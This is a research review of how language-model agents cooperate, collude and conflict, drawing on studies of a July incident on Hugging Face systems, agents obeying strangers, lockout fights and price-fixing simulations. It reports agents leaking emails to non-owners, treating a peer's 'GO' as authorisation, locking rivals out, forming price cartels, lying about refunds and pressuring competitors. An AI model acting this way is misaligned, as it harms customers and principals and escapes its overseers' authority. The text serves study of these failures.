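Most of these agents evidently hoped to improve their own scores, but that doesn't explain why some gave up their own chance to do so. *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize* points out that cheating for a reward fails if the agent ends up with none. It suggests that cooperative reinforcement learning taught the model to sacrifice its own reward when the group would gain more.

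However, the sacrifices may have required very little concern for others. If an experiment ended an agent's run but raised 100 peers' chances of success by one percentage point each, the peers would together gain one expected success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing its own task would volunteer only if it valued a peer's success more than half as much as its own, while an agent with a 2% chance would need to value it only slightly more than a fiftieth as much. Many of the real volunteers had little budget left or believed they had already spoiled their attempts. Their choices are evidence against pure self-interest, but they don't show that the agents would have made a large sacrifice.

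Persistence helps explain how agents found one another. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to take part in the message board when their tasks were harder and they had reasoned for longer. An agent that rarely gives up has more chances to discover other agents. But persistence at its own task would lead it to accept help more readily than give it.

An agent might also help others because it expects something in return. Agents on the board generally kept the same names, so a helpful agent could build a reputation. This could explain why agents shared information early in their runs, but some arranged for information to reach the board after their runs ended. One noted that it would never see the result and called the act altruistic.

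An agent might give information away like this because it identifies with its copies. If it treated a copy's success as its own, it would still have something to gain after its run ended. It could also simply be obeying, if another agent had asked for the information. The agents' actions alone don't distinguish between these explanations.

### Wanting to cooperate and being able to

Perrault and Wilder distinguish how much agents want to cooperate from how easily they can. Agents may want to cooperate because they value one another's success or share a goal. Cooperation is easier when, for example, they can communicate, have a reputation system, or are similar enough to predict one another's choices.

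Copies of the same model have a large advantage when cooperating with agents outside their team. Perrault and Wilder suggest that copies may guess the same places to leave messages. Wijk and colleagues observed that agents often understood messages that seemed far too short to make sense without more context. Two agents also appear to have independently invented the same way of organising a mailbox. Agents that were only moderately willing to help may therefore have reached a level of cooperation that less similar agents would need much more effort to achieve.

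If the agents cooperated mainly because similarity made it easy, they should cooperate less with unfamiliar models. If they valued helping any agent they met, they should keep trying to cooperate even when coordination is difficult. Researchers could test which explanation is right by running a similar but secure experiment in which half the agents use another company's model and the tasks and means of communication stay the same.

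Perrault and Wilder's experiments included GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July incident. In their simulated economy, models earned credits and faced shutdown if they ran out. Sol valued another agent's credits as highly as its own when the researchers described that agent as its "continuation", its "fork" or a model with similar goals.

Sol also often accepted its own shutdown if this gave 10,000 extra credits to an agent described as its "continuation", but almost never did so for one described as a "fork". Only the wording differed, so how much Sol favors another agent seems to depend partly on how closely the wording links that agent to Sol.

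Another result counts against the idea that Sol helps copies of itself because it expects them to make the same choice. When the researchers told Sol that they would repeat the test many times and measure the average credits a model obtained, it became less cooperative and mostly maximised its own immediate credits, even though cooperation between copies would have been especially worthwhile.

These experiments can't explain the incident on their own, because only about 5% of the agents involved were instances of Sol. The rest were instances of an internal research model that OpenAI has since deactivated and the outside investigators could not query.

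They also suggest caution about the reasons agents give. In several settings, Sol's behaviour changed in ways that the summaries of its reasoning barely mentioned. Wijk and colleagues had the agents' full reasoning, which may be more reliable than summaries. Perrault and Wilder could read GLM 5.3's full reasoning, which gave a matching explanation for most changes in its behaviour, but not all. Helping may therefore have influenced more agents than the 21 that mentioned it.

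### Agents that obey strangers

Agents also defer to people who have no authority over them. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents their own machines, email accounts and access to group chats. Each agent had an owner, who had set it up and controlled it. For two weeks, twenty researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

The agents carried out most requests from people other than their owners if the requests didn't look openly harmful. One researcher claimed to be in a hurry and got an agent to provide a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to the researcher. The agent then handed over the text of nine unrelated emails.

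In another case, a researcher persuaded an agent to adopt a set of written rules that the researcher could still edit. When the researcher added new rules, the agent followed them, removing people from the chat server and trying to get other agents to shut down. It also shared the rules with another agent without being asked, which could have spread the researcher's influence.

Shapira and colleagues argue that such agents lack a stakeholder model, meaning a reliable representation of whom they serve, whom else their actions affect, and what they owe each person. The agents in their study tended to satisfy whoever had written most recently, urgently or forcefully. Language models receive instructions and other information as text in the same context, which makes it hard for them to tell an owner's command from a stranger's.

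The agents did respond when their owners exercised authority. Under pressure from a researcher, one agent spent over an hour promising to leave a chat server. It changed course as soon as its owner said it could stay. Until then, it had not put its owner's interests ahead of the researcher's demands.

This study offers another possible explanation for the July incident. Four of the six agents ran on Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot had trained as an orchestrator, and two ran on Claude Opus 4.6. Agents on each model obeyed strangers. Ordinary training to be helpful may be enough to make a model follow whoever is addressing it, person or agent. However, the study had no versions of the models without team training, so it cannot separate the effects of the two kinds of training. It also looked for individual failures and did not measure how often they occurred.

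In one case, contact between two agents made them more careful. A researcher had asked each of them to move a file, and one refused while the other complied. When they later discussed this in a shared chat, the agent that had refused warned the other that the requests looked like an attempt to probe their systems. The other agreed to stop complying with such requests from that researcher. It also asked their owner how cautious they should be, whereas the agents in the July incident had taken questions like this to one another.

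## Conflict and collusion between agents with separate goals

In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, agents could finish their work only by undoing one another's, whereas an agent that gives a stranger its owner's emails can still finish its own work.

Anthropic ran three instances of the same model, each on its own virtual machine, and told each to port a Python program on a fourth machine to a different language (Rust, Go or TypeScript). The instances initially had no information about one another. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model it tested.

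Agents on every model quickly assumed that the others were deliberately obstructing them. They shut down one another's programs, locked one another's accounts, and disguised their own code as something harmless or as another agent's work.

Anthropic sorted the outcomes into four kinds. An episode ended by force if one agent took away the others' access, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on how to end the conflict. In the remaining episodes, the conflict was never resolved.

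Mythos 5 reached a truce in about 118 of its 120 episodes (98%). Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models usually settled within two hours.

The 98% figure overstates how peacefully Mythos 5 behaved. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, one agent locked the others out, then restored their access and negotiated, and Anthropic counted these as truces too. One Mythos Preview agent considered a lockout even though it might harm "real colleagues", because an endless fight could leave the program unusable. Anthropic concludes that models better at carrying out tasks aren't necessarily better at coordinating and can resort to force sooner.

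Agents could reach truces once they realised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. Anthropic thinks Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 did worst because they repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do.

### What a truce costs the principals

It is unclear whether this was a conflict between principals. Anthropic says the instructions came from users, but not whether those users were rivals or colleagues who hadn't talked to each other. The agents also had no payoffs, so the set-up doesn't determine what a user would lose if another language won.

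If one company gave all three orders, the orders were a mistake, and an agent would serve the company best by stopping to ask which language the company wanted. In many of the truces, the agents came close to this by removing their harmful code, writing down what had happened and asking for a human to step in.

In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed among themselves to compare the speed of the three versions and keep the fastest. In one case, the Rust agent proposed the contest because it expected Rust to win, and reminded itself not to look as if it was choosing measurements that favored Rust. The Go and TypeScript agents lost and abandoned their users' instructions.

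A single company might reasonably use such a contest to choose a language, although speed may matter less than which language its programmers know. For three separate principals, the terms matter a great deal. Suppose each principal values a version in its own language at 9, a version in another language at 3, and a program that the fight keeps breaking at 0. All three would then prefer any truce to the fight. A contest that each language is equally likely to win is worth (9 + 3 + 3) / 3 = 5 to each principal. But if the choice of measurement gives Rust an 80% chance of winning and the others 10% each, the contest is worth 7.8 to Rust's principal and only 3.6 to each of the others. If the other two agents accept those terms, they end the fight but leave their principals worse off than an even contest would.

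*The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, concludes that agents should never have the final say on whether they have done what their users wanted. It also points out that an orchestrator with real control could have prevented the fight by choosing one language before work began. That remedy requires someone with authority over all the agents. Three departments of one company can appoint an orchestrator fairly easily, but three competing companies would first have to agree on who controls it.

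### Sellers that stop competing

Anthropic also placed three to eight agents in a market where they all sold the same product, paid the same wholesale price and tried to maximise their own profits. If buyers choose the cheapest offer, competition should push the price down almost to the wholesale price. Suppose four sellers pay 10 per unit and share 100 buyers equally at a price of 15. Each earns 25 × 5 = 125. A seller that drops its price to 14.99 takes all the buyers and earns 499, until the others respond.

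In a private channel, one agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had colluded to set minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, they still matched one another's prices to the penny using the public list of offers.

The sellers cooperate successfully, since they all earn more than they would by competing, but they do so at their customers' expense. To make peace, some agents in the migration experiment abandoned their users' instructions. Here, the agreement benefits every principal that has an agent in the game and harms the customers, who have no agent in it.

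*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) used a market of four sellers in which both the gain and the harm can be calculated. The products differ slightly, so a cheaper seller attracts more customers but not all of them. Each unit costs 1 to supply. The competitive price is 1.33, and the price that maximises the sellers' joint profit is 2.05.

| | Competitive price | Joint-profit price |
|---|---|---|
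| Price | 1.33 | 2.05 |
| Profit per seller | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Potential customers who buy nothing | 2% | 24% |

Lee's demand formula implies that raising the price from the competitive level to the joint-profit level harms customers more than it benefits the four sellers. Per potential customer, the sellers together gain about 0.48 and customers lose about 0.66.

Sellers can keep prices high out of self-interest alone. If one seller drops its price to 1.50 while the other three stay at 2.05, its profit for that period rises from 0.20 to 0.34. If the others respond by returning to the competitive price, it then earns 0.08 per period, 0.12 less than before the cut. Two such periods cost it more than it gained, so a selfish seller that expects many more rounds does better to keep its price at 2.05. Sellers' patience is likewise a central condition for collusion in the pricing model in *On the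 Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026).

An explicit agreement on minimum prices would normally be illegal for human sellers. Lee notes that matching prices on a public list is harder to prosecute because antitrust law generally requires an agreement. High prices don't prove that agents are cooperating. In Lee's markets, agents running one OpenAI model raised prices above the level that maximised joint profit, so they drove customers away and captured none of the gain from collusion.

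### Copies that defect together

In Anthropic's repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents all defected at once even though they could talk to one another. Anthropic reports neither the payoffs nor how often this happened, so the result is best read as an illustration. Similar reasoning led the sellers in the pricing game to the same high price but led these players to betray one another, which suggests that similarity doesn't necessarily make agents cooperative.

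Similar agents could cooperate if they expected to make the same choice. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes experiments in which language models were given a score for their similarity to their partner before choosing. They generally cooperated more when the score was higher. However, it made little difference whether the score came from a meaningful test of strategic behaviour or was arbitrary, and the models tended to overestimate how similar they were to other models. A misleading score could therefore lead an agent to cooperate with a partner that intended to exploit it.

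### What gets self-interested models to cooperate

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent comparison. It tested six models, all now old, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, and told each to maximise its own points.

The models played four games: the prisoner's dilemma, a public goods game in which players can benefit from others' contributions without making their own, a trust game in which one player can invest and the other can keep the proceeds, and the traveller's dilemma. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If they name the same price, both receive it. If not, both receive the lower price, but the player who named it gets a $2 bonus and the other pays a $2 penalty. Both would do well by naming $5, but each has an incentive to name a price just below the other's.

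In games played only once, the recent models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned before answering. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time, but it usually withheld its contribution in the public goods game.

Tewolde and colleagues then changed the rules in ways that could make cooperation worthwhile even for a selfish player. In one version, the same players met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. In each round of the benchmark's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 points each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and its partner 0. A game lasts five rounds on average, so two players who keep cooperating can expect 2 × 5 = 10 points each. A player who always defects, against a partner who cooperates only in the first round, can expect 3 + 1 × 4 = 7.

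In another version, players changed partners every round and saw their new partner's record. They could also hand their decision to a mediator with a public plan, such as cooperating only if everyone used the mediator, or sign a contract that moved points between players. If a contract makes a lone defector give its partner 1.5 points, cooperating earns more than defecting whatever the other player does. It earns 2 points instead of 1.5 against a cooperator, and 1.5 instead of 1 against a defector. The models proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on which to use.

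In the table, 0 is the result if everyone defects and 1 is the result if everyone cooperates. The right-hand column shows the results when the researchers simulated users switching to the models that earned the most points.

| Rules | All six models equally common | After users switch |
|---|---|---|
| Single game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Same partner repeatedly | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| New partner, with its own record | 0.32 | not tested |
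| New partner, with its record and its past partners' records | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The models' most common explanation for cooperating was their own gain. The high scores are therefore weak evidence of whether models care how the other player does, since a model loyal only to its own side would sign the same contract as one that wanted to help the other player.

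The poor results with reputation are more worrying, because agents from different companies will often meet as strangers. The models cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in its last round than with one that had no record. Tewolde suggests that contracts and mediators are easier to use because they make the new incentives explicit, while a player has to interpret a record and guess what it means for the next round. The tests also gave the models no way to agree on how to judge one another's records, so a different design might work better.

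Average scores can also hide an uneven split of the benefits. Under contracts, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning scored 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.56. Scores above 1 are possible because contracts move points between players. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice in these games. An agent that signs too generous a contract costs its principal money, as did the agents that accepted an unfavourable contest.

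The researchers ran each match-up only three times, so differences between individual models are less certain than differences between sets of rules. Among hundreds of benchmarks on three public leaderboards in April 2026, they found only two concerned with multi-agent systems: Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a vending-machine business, and a group of tests of financial knowledge.

### When every user has an agent

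Games with numerical payoffs leave out much of what happens when ordinary users share resources. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues (2026) simulated users whose agents did everyday tasks with shared resources, such as a computing budget, a codebase or the money for a group food order. They tested models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, and released three of their four environments as a benchmark, MAMUBench.

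In all four environments, the group did worse when each user had their own agent than when one agent served everyone. The problems varied considerably by model and task. Some teams stalled as they grew. Agents also overrode other users' requests, or made unsupported claims about what other people wanted or had done.

These results don't show how much of the loss came from conflicting interests. A single agent that serves every user sees all the requests in one context, while separate agents have to exchange them, so some of the loss would occur even if every user wanted the same thing. Overriding another user's request is closer to a real conflict, because one user gains at another's expense.

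The remedies that worked also suggest a mixture of causes. When agents shared a budget, appointing a leader and stating clear priorities helped. When agents ordered food, blocking them from ordering until they had read their messages rescued more failed orders than retrying did. Reading messages fixes a failure to communicate, while a leader with clear priorities can also settle whose request comes first.

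### Sellers that run different models

Much of the evidence so far comes from copies of one model, but competing companies will often buy their agents from different developers. Differences between the agents could make collusion harder, since each has to predict how an unfamiliar rival will respond.

Lee tested this with cheap models from four companies: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek model. The four sellers in a market could all use one model, be split evenly between two, or each use a different one. There were 11 combinations, and Lee ran each 20 times for 200 periods. The agents couldn't communicate and didn't know the demand formula. Lee measured collusion by how far average profit had moved from the competitive level towards the joint maximum:

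Collusion index = (average profit − competitive profit) / (joint-maximum profit − competitive profit)

With the profits in the price table above, an average profit of 0.14 gives (0.14 − 0.08) / (0.20 − 0.08) = 0.5, so the sellers captured half the possible gain. Sellers captured 79% of the possible gain in markets with four Claude sellers, 72% in those with four Gemini sellers, 24% in DeepSeek markets and none in GPT markets.

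Overall, mixed markets were not significantly less collusive than single-model markets. The level of collusion depended heavily on which models took part. Gemini started at the highest price and kept it there, so markets that included it were more collusive than the single-model markets of their participants. Claude started lower and followed its rivals' price cuts, so markets that included it were less collusive. When all four sellers used different models, collusion was significantly lower than the single-model average.

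The sellers that kept prices high did not earn the most. In mixed markets, DeepSeek made the largest profits, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. Gemini's rivals priced a few cents below it, and once the market had settled, Gemini cut its own price in response to a new undercut only about one time in five. Its high prices benefited its competitors at its principal's expense, which is a poor result for a seller instructed to maximise its own profit. Gemini's rare responses also make the high prices look less like a carefully enforced bargain, since a seller that seldom punishes undercutting gives its rivals little reason to stop.

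Lee also describes a study by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which pairs of models acted as sellers and chose how much to produce. The study tested GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and found that pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model.

### Instructions to seek profit

The agents in the pricing experiments were told to maximise profit, and companies will give their own agents the same instruction. They were not told to collude. Lee's prompt, for instance, mentioned neither coordination nor the other firms' strategies. The results show what a model may do for a principal that asks only for profit. A principal that also told its agent to respect competition law might get a different result.

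Telling agents not to collude may not be enough. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' experiment, a ban that appeared only in the prompt didn't reduce collusion, while outside enforcement did. Prompts can still have large effects. Lee notes that in an earlier study by Fish and colleagues, apparently harmless differences in wording changed how much GPT-4 agents colluded.

Instructions also limit what the social dilemmas can show. A model told to maximise its points will defect in a prisoner's dilemma played once if it follows that instruction, so defecting may reflect obedience more than a lack of concern for others. Models differ even here, and in Malenfant's scripted game Claude Fable 5 usually helped even though it understood that helping would reduce its reward.

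### Artificial settings

Anthropic says something it had seen in real use inspired the migration experiment. But the researchers deliberately gave the agents contradictory orders and enough control over the shared machine to lock one another out. *The Agents Called a Truce* points out that these two conditions rarely occur together in ordinary use, and that the experiments covered only Claude models. The experiments show how a conflict can escalate and end once it has begun, but the 98% figure can't be used to estimate how often such conflicts happen or to predict how agents from several companies would resolve them.

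The pricing results depend on design choices that a company might make for ordinary reasons, such as saving money. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using a language model to set prices. In one, the agent saw the full recent price history, including its rivals' prices, and chose a new price every period. In the other, it saw a summary of how its own prices had performed and updated its pricing only every 25 periods. At each update, it gave a list of prices with probabilities, and the system drew prices from that list until the next update.

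Agents that saw their rivals' prices could keep prices high against copies of themselves, even in a market where the cheapest seller took every customer. Such an agent can hold a high price and check whether its rivals follow. Agents that saw mainly their own results moved towards competitive prices, since they learn that a failed attempt at a high price lost money.

In some markets that combined different designs, one agent set a high price, its rival learned to sell just below it, and the first occasionally dropped its price to win some customers before raising it again. Both sellers' prices could stay above cost without ever settling. Bichler and colleagues avoid calling any of this collusion because the word has a specific legal meaning. Their results suggest that testing a model in one market does little to predict how it will behave when another company gives it different information.

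*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* says that companies have used language models for pricing too recently to provide enough public data from real markets. Older pricing software provides some indirect evidence. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that profit margins rose when both stations in a local market adopted such software, but not when only one did. That software differed from today's agents, but the finding suggests that high prices among automated sellers can occur outside laboratory experiments.

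### The effect of orchestration training

None of these studies compares a model before and after orchestration training. Malenfant comes closest, having trained open models either to imitate scripted examples of one agent helping another or through reinforcement learning that rewarded the target actions, and then tested the models in the same game. But this training taught the models to play that game, not to manage subagents.

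The single games in *CoopEval* would be a good before-and-after test of whether orchestration training gives a model a general habit of helping. Recent models score close to zero in them, so a rise should be easy to see. Games with contracts would be much less informative because self-interested models already cooperate in them. A pricing market would show whether the same habit makes sellers compete less and so raises prices for customers.

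The researchers would also need a third version of the model, trained with the same amount of reinforcement learning but on tasks it does alone. Tewolde cites work by Li and Shirado in which models trained for stronger reasoning cooperated less in social dilemmas. If team training raised cooperation while the extra reasoning practice lowered it, comparing the model before and after training might show no change.

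## Training models to deal with agents that serve someone else

Published research on training teams of language models includes little conflict between agents. Zhang's survey collected 84 works, 51 of which fit one of its reward types. Ten of those give every agent the same reward, 15 combine several types, and only four reward agents purely for their own results. A model that will buy, sell or negotiate for a principal needs practice with agents that serve someone else, which it can't get when all the agents share a reward.

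### What the training would have to add

Suppose a developer wants to train a purchasing agent to deal with suppliers' sales agents. The sales agents need principals of their own, so that training scores the purchasing agent on what its company gets and each sales agent on what its supplier gets. Some of the other agents in training should still work for the purchasing agent's company, so that the model can learn to share the company's price limit with colleagues but not with suppliers.

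The payoffs need to vary too. If the two sides only haggle over a fixed sum, the model may learn to treat every counterpart as an enemy. Some deals should let both sides gain, for example when the supplier needs a later delivery date and the buyer would accept one for a lower price.

The counterparts in training should include unfamiliar models, because an agent that trains only with copies of itself may learn to deal only with its own habits. Each side should also have private information and a reason to hide it. The game should reveal some of this information later, or the agent will never learn which claims were lies.

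Broken promises need lasting consequences, which are hard to create when every rollout starts with an empty context. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, an agent that promises to cooperate and then defects gains 2, because it gets 5 instead of 3. If its partner then defects in every later meeting, the agent loses 2 each time. When the chance of another meeting is always p, the expected number of later meetings is p / (1 − p), so breaking the promise raises the agent's expected total whenever p is below one half. In a rollout that ends with the deal, p is zero. Training would have to link deals so that an agent's score includes later losses caused by its earlier conduct.

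### What three kinds of reward encourage

Anderson compares three kinds of multi-agent training and warns that each can teach bad habits:

| Training | What raises an agent's score | What the agent may also learn |
|---|---|---|
| Fully cooperative | The team's result | To drop its own task for one its peers assign, and to write messages too terse for people to follow |
| Relative performance | Its apparent contribution compared with the others' | To free-ride, claim credit and hide its work |
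| Competitive | Its own success against rivals | To exploit, threaten or control other agents |

Most of these claims are predictions. The best evidence concerns cooperative training, which OpenAI blames for part of the July incident, and competitive training, which Anthropic has tried. Anderson illustrates relative rewards with automated research in which every agent can see the others' work. If training reinforces only the best contributions, agents gain by making their work hard for others to use.

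Relative rewards can also remove any reason to cooperate. If an agent's score is its own payoff minus its rival's, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma earns 3 − 3 = 0, the same as mutual defection (1 − 1 = 0), while defecting against a cooperator earns 5 − 0 = 5.

Competitive training might make agents harder to correct. An agent that has learned to resist pressure from rivals may also resist its own developer's attempts to change its goal. Anderson also doubts that a language-model grader would prevent these side effects, because if bad behaviour still earns a high reward, training pushes models towards subtler versions that the grader misses.

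### Rival vending machines

In Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the company Andon Labs, several models each run a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year and can email one another. According to the instructions in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5, each model must maximise its profits relative to its rivals', and only the most profitable agents will continue to operate, while the others will be shut down.

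Andon Labs saw Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview form price cartels, lie about paying refunds and use their control of supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. According to Anderson, Anthropic attributed such behaviour to training on business tasks and training to resist adversarial agents. This resistance should stop a model from falling for scams or giving in to pressure, but the training seems to have made Claude more willing to deceive and pressure others. Anthropic did not use that training for Opus 4.8.

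Only part of the bad behaviour then disappeared, although Anderson writes that all of it did. The testers' own report, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026), describes no cases of the earlier deception or power-seeking, but Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often than the earlier models. In one run it accepted a rival's proposal, raised its prices for the main drinks by about 34%, and later noted that the collusion had held. It also frequently threatened a price war against agents that departed from the agreed price. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 also implies that Opus 4.8 colluded, since it describes Fable 5's rate of collusion as more than double that of Opus 4.8.

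Opus 4.8 was also much easier to cheat. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 in one run for a "membership". Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted. The commentator thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, also noted that the model had become somewhat worse in adversarial situations and thought the missing training was probably the cause.

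The comparison can't isolate the effect of that training, because the two models may differ in other ways. Some of the poor business results also came from the test settings. Opus 4.8 did much better with less reasoning, probably because it filled its context less often and so remembered more, but it still did worse than Opus 4.7.

When Opus 4.8 turned down an unethical option, it usually seemed to do so to avoid a penalty, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had often cited ethics. A model that behaves well only to avoid penalties may cheat when it expects none, so adding consequences to training won't be enough if the model can tell when they are absent.

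Claude Fable 5 was worse again in June 2026. It planned to turn a competitor into a dependent customer so it could control the competitor's prices, and it invented a cheaper quote to put pressure on a supplier. In other business simulations by the same testers, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*. Opus 4.8 did so in 4 of 12, according to NeuronFeed. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in ten, but the Arena results show a difference in the same direction.

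Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" and then pursued it as "market stabilization". It sometimes reasoned that nobody real would be harmed, yet it refused to commit insurance fraud even under pressure. Anthropic doesn't say in its account of these tests whether Fable 5 received the training that Opus 4.8 lacked, so the return of such misconduct doesn't confirm or refute Anthropic's explanation.

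According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, Claude Opus 5 joined or proposed price agreements and then broke 11 truces across all its runs, while GPT broke two and Kimi broke one. The Arena's instructions encourage this. A truce that raises two rivals' profits equally doesn't put either ahead, but the agent that breaks it can pull ahead. A company that wants profit, and will need the same suppliers and competitors next year, should not train its agent to get ahead of its rivals.

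### Teaching agents to check who is asking

OpenAI's planned training addresses the opposite weakness, agents that go along too readily with others. In the July incident, one agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorised it. Another agent wrote "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline. The hesitant agent treated this as authorisation and carried on.

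OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes new reinforcement learning environments that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions. Other environments will train agents to stay within their original task and permissions when they come across new tools, exposed passwords or persuasive peers. OpenAI is also expanding its use of graders that assess how an agent completed a task as well as whether it did. These graders give credit for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

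OpenAI announced these changes in August 2026 without measurements of their effect. It did measure protections that don't change the model's weights. On a test of whether models compromise infrastructure during the same kind of security evaluation, ChatGPT's usual harness and system prompt could reduce the rate of compromise more than a hundredfold. Better instructions and software may therefore prevent much of this behaviour before any retraining, at least in situations like the test.

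Training a model to distrust other agents can make it refuse legitimate instructions. If every unexpected instruction in training were unauthorised, a model could earn full reward by refusing all of them, which would make it useless as a subagent. Developers could prevent this by giving the model identical requests from its orchestrator and from an outsider, so that only the sender's authority determines the right response. This would teach the model whom to obey, but not how to reach agreements with agents that have no authority over it, as a purchasing agent must do with a sales agent.

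### Why ordinary reinforcement learning produced selfish play

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained models on such situations using three two-player games: a repeated prisoner's dilemma with neutral labels for the moves; a game about dividing hats, books and balls; and Trust-and-Split, in which the players can also talk.

In each round of Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins. Each receives a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values each at 1 point. Both send a message and then claim a number of coins. If the claims add up to more than ten, the coins are divided in proportion to them. The game then reveals both hands and both claims, so each player can see whether the other lied or was greedy.

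The pair earns the most, 100 points a round, when the player with the winning hand takes all ten coins. That averages 50 points per player if each wins half the time. If both always claim all ten coins, each gets five, so the player with the winning hand earns 50 points and the other earns 5, for an average of 27.5.

The researchers trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with ordinary reinforcement learning, rewarding each agent for its own points. In all three games, the models ended up with the greedy payoff. Some Qwen models briefly did better in the two dividing games before dropping back to it. In Trust-and-Split, the agents reported their hands honestly but then claimed every coin.

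Within a single round, an agent always earns more points by claiming more against a greedy player. Its only selfish reason to hold back is that the other player might hold back in return later. Ordinary reinforcement learning treats the other player as a fixed part of the environment, although that player is learning too. If the other player doesn't yet reciprocate, holding back only loses the agent points, so training discourages both players from holding back before reciprocity can develop.

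### How Advantage Alignment changes the update

Advantage Alignment, which Piche and colleagues adapted from earlier work on small neural networks, takes account of the other player's learning. An ordinary update uses only the agent's own advantage, counted from the current round onward. Advantage Alignment adds a second term:

Adjusted advantage = A_own(t) + β · γ · A_other(t) · Σ γ^(t−k) · A_own(k), summed over earlier rounds k

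A_other(t) is the other player's advantage in the current round. The sum measures how well the agent has done in earlier rounds, with γ giving more weight to recent ones. β sets the strength of the whole term, so β = 0 gives the ordinary update.

The method assumes that the other player tends to repeat moves that lead to reward. If the agent does something now that benefits the other player, it adds to the reward that followed the other player's earlier moves and makes those moves more likely to recur. This is useful only if those moves were good for the agent.

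In a simplified example with invented numbers, β and γ are both 1. Leaving the coins to the other player has an advantage of −1 for the agent and +2 for the other player, while claiming them all has an advantage of +1 for the agent and −2 for the other player.

| The agent's move | Earlier rounds went well (sum = +2) | Earlier rounds went badly (sum = −2) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the coins | −1 + 2 × 2 = +3 | −1 + 2 × (−2) = −5 |
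| Claim them all | 1 + (−2) × 2 = −3 | 1 + (−2) × (−2) = +5 |

Ordinary training would encourage greed in both columns. The adjusted update encourages generosity after good treatment and greed after bad treatment, although nobody has told the model to reciprocate.

To reduce random variation, Piche and colleagues also compared games that started from the same random seed, so that the players drew the same hands. They had the model play some games against earlier versions of itself to keep it from adapting only to the way it currently plays.

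### How the trained agents treated selfish opponents

The researchers also trained agents on the sum of both players' points, which amounts to a team reward. Here are the average points per round for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in Trust-and-Split:

| How the agent trained | With a copy | Against a selfish agent | What the selfish agent earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| On its own points | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
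| On the sum of both players' points | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| With Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The agents trained with a shared reward cooperated almost perfectly with their copies, but selfish agents exploited them easily. When paired with selfish agents, they scored fewer points than two selfish agents earn when playing each other. This is direct evidence that team-trained agents can keep helping an unfamiliar, selfish partner even when it hurts them, although they were tested in the same game they had trained on.

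Agents trained with Advantage Alignment lost little to selfish agents and cooperated fairly well with copies of themselves. They weren't entirely fair to the more generous team-trained agents, earning 44.9 points to their partners' 37.1. Their behaviour was somewhere between a reciprocator's and a loyalist's.

In a harder test, a new model trained to beat a fixed opponent. Against OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, set to reason only briefly, the learner began to profit after about 50 training steps. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock and asked for more coins on that basis, and the larger model accepted. Against an agent trained with Advantage Alignment, the learner found no way to get ahead and learned to cooperate. Ordinary reinforcement learning can therefore teach cooperation if the partner already reciprocates.

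Without the added term, every run produced a greedy model, and the average reward in the repeated prisoner's dilemma fell from 2.96 to 1.0. Prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in that game but did not produce robust cooperation in the other two.

The method is not yet reliable. Two of the eight main training runs still produced greedy agents, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3 7B, ended in malformed output. The games had only two players, and both sides trained on versions of the same model.

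Training also requires access to the other player's rewards. A developer has that access in a simulation, but a company could not train this way on live dealings with a supplier whose profits it can't see. Once trained, the agent needs only its own observations.

### From games to working teams

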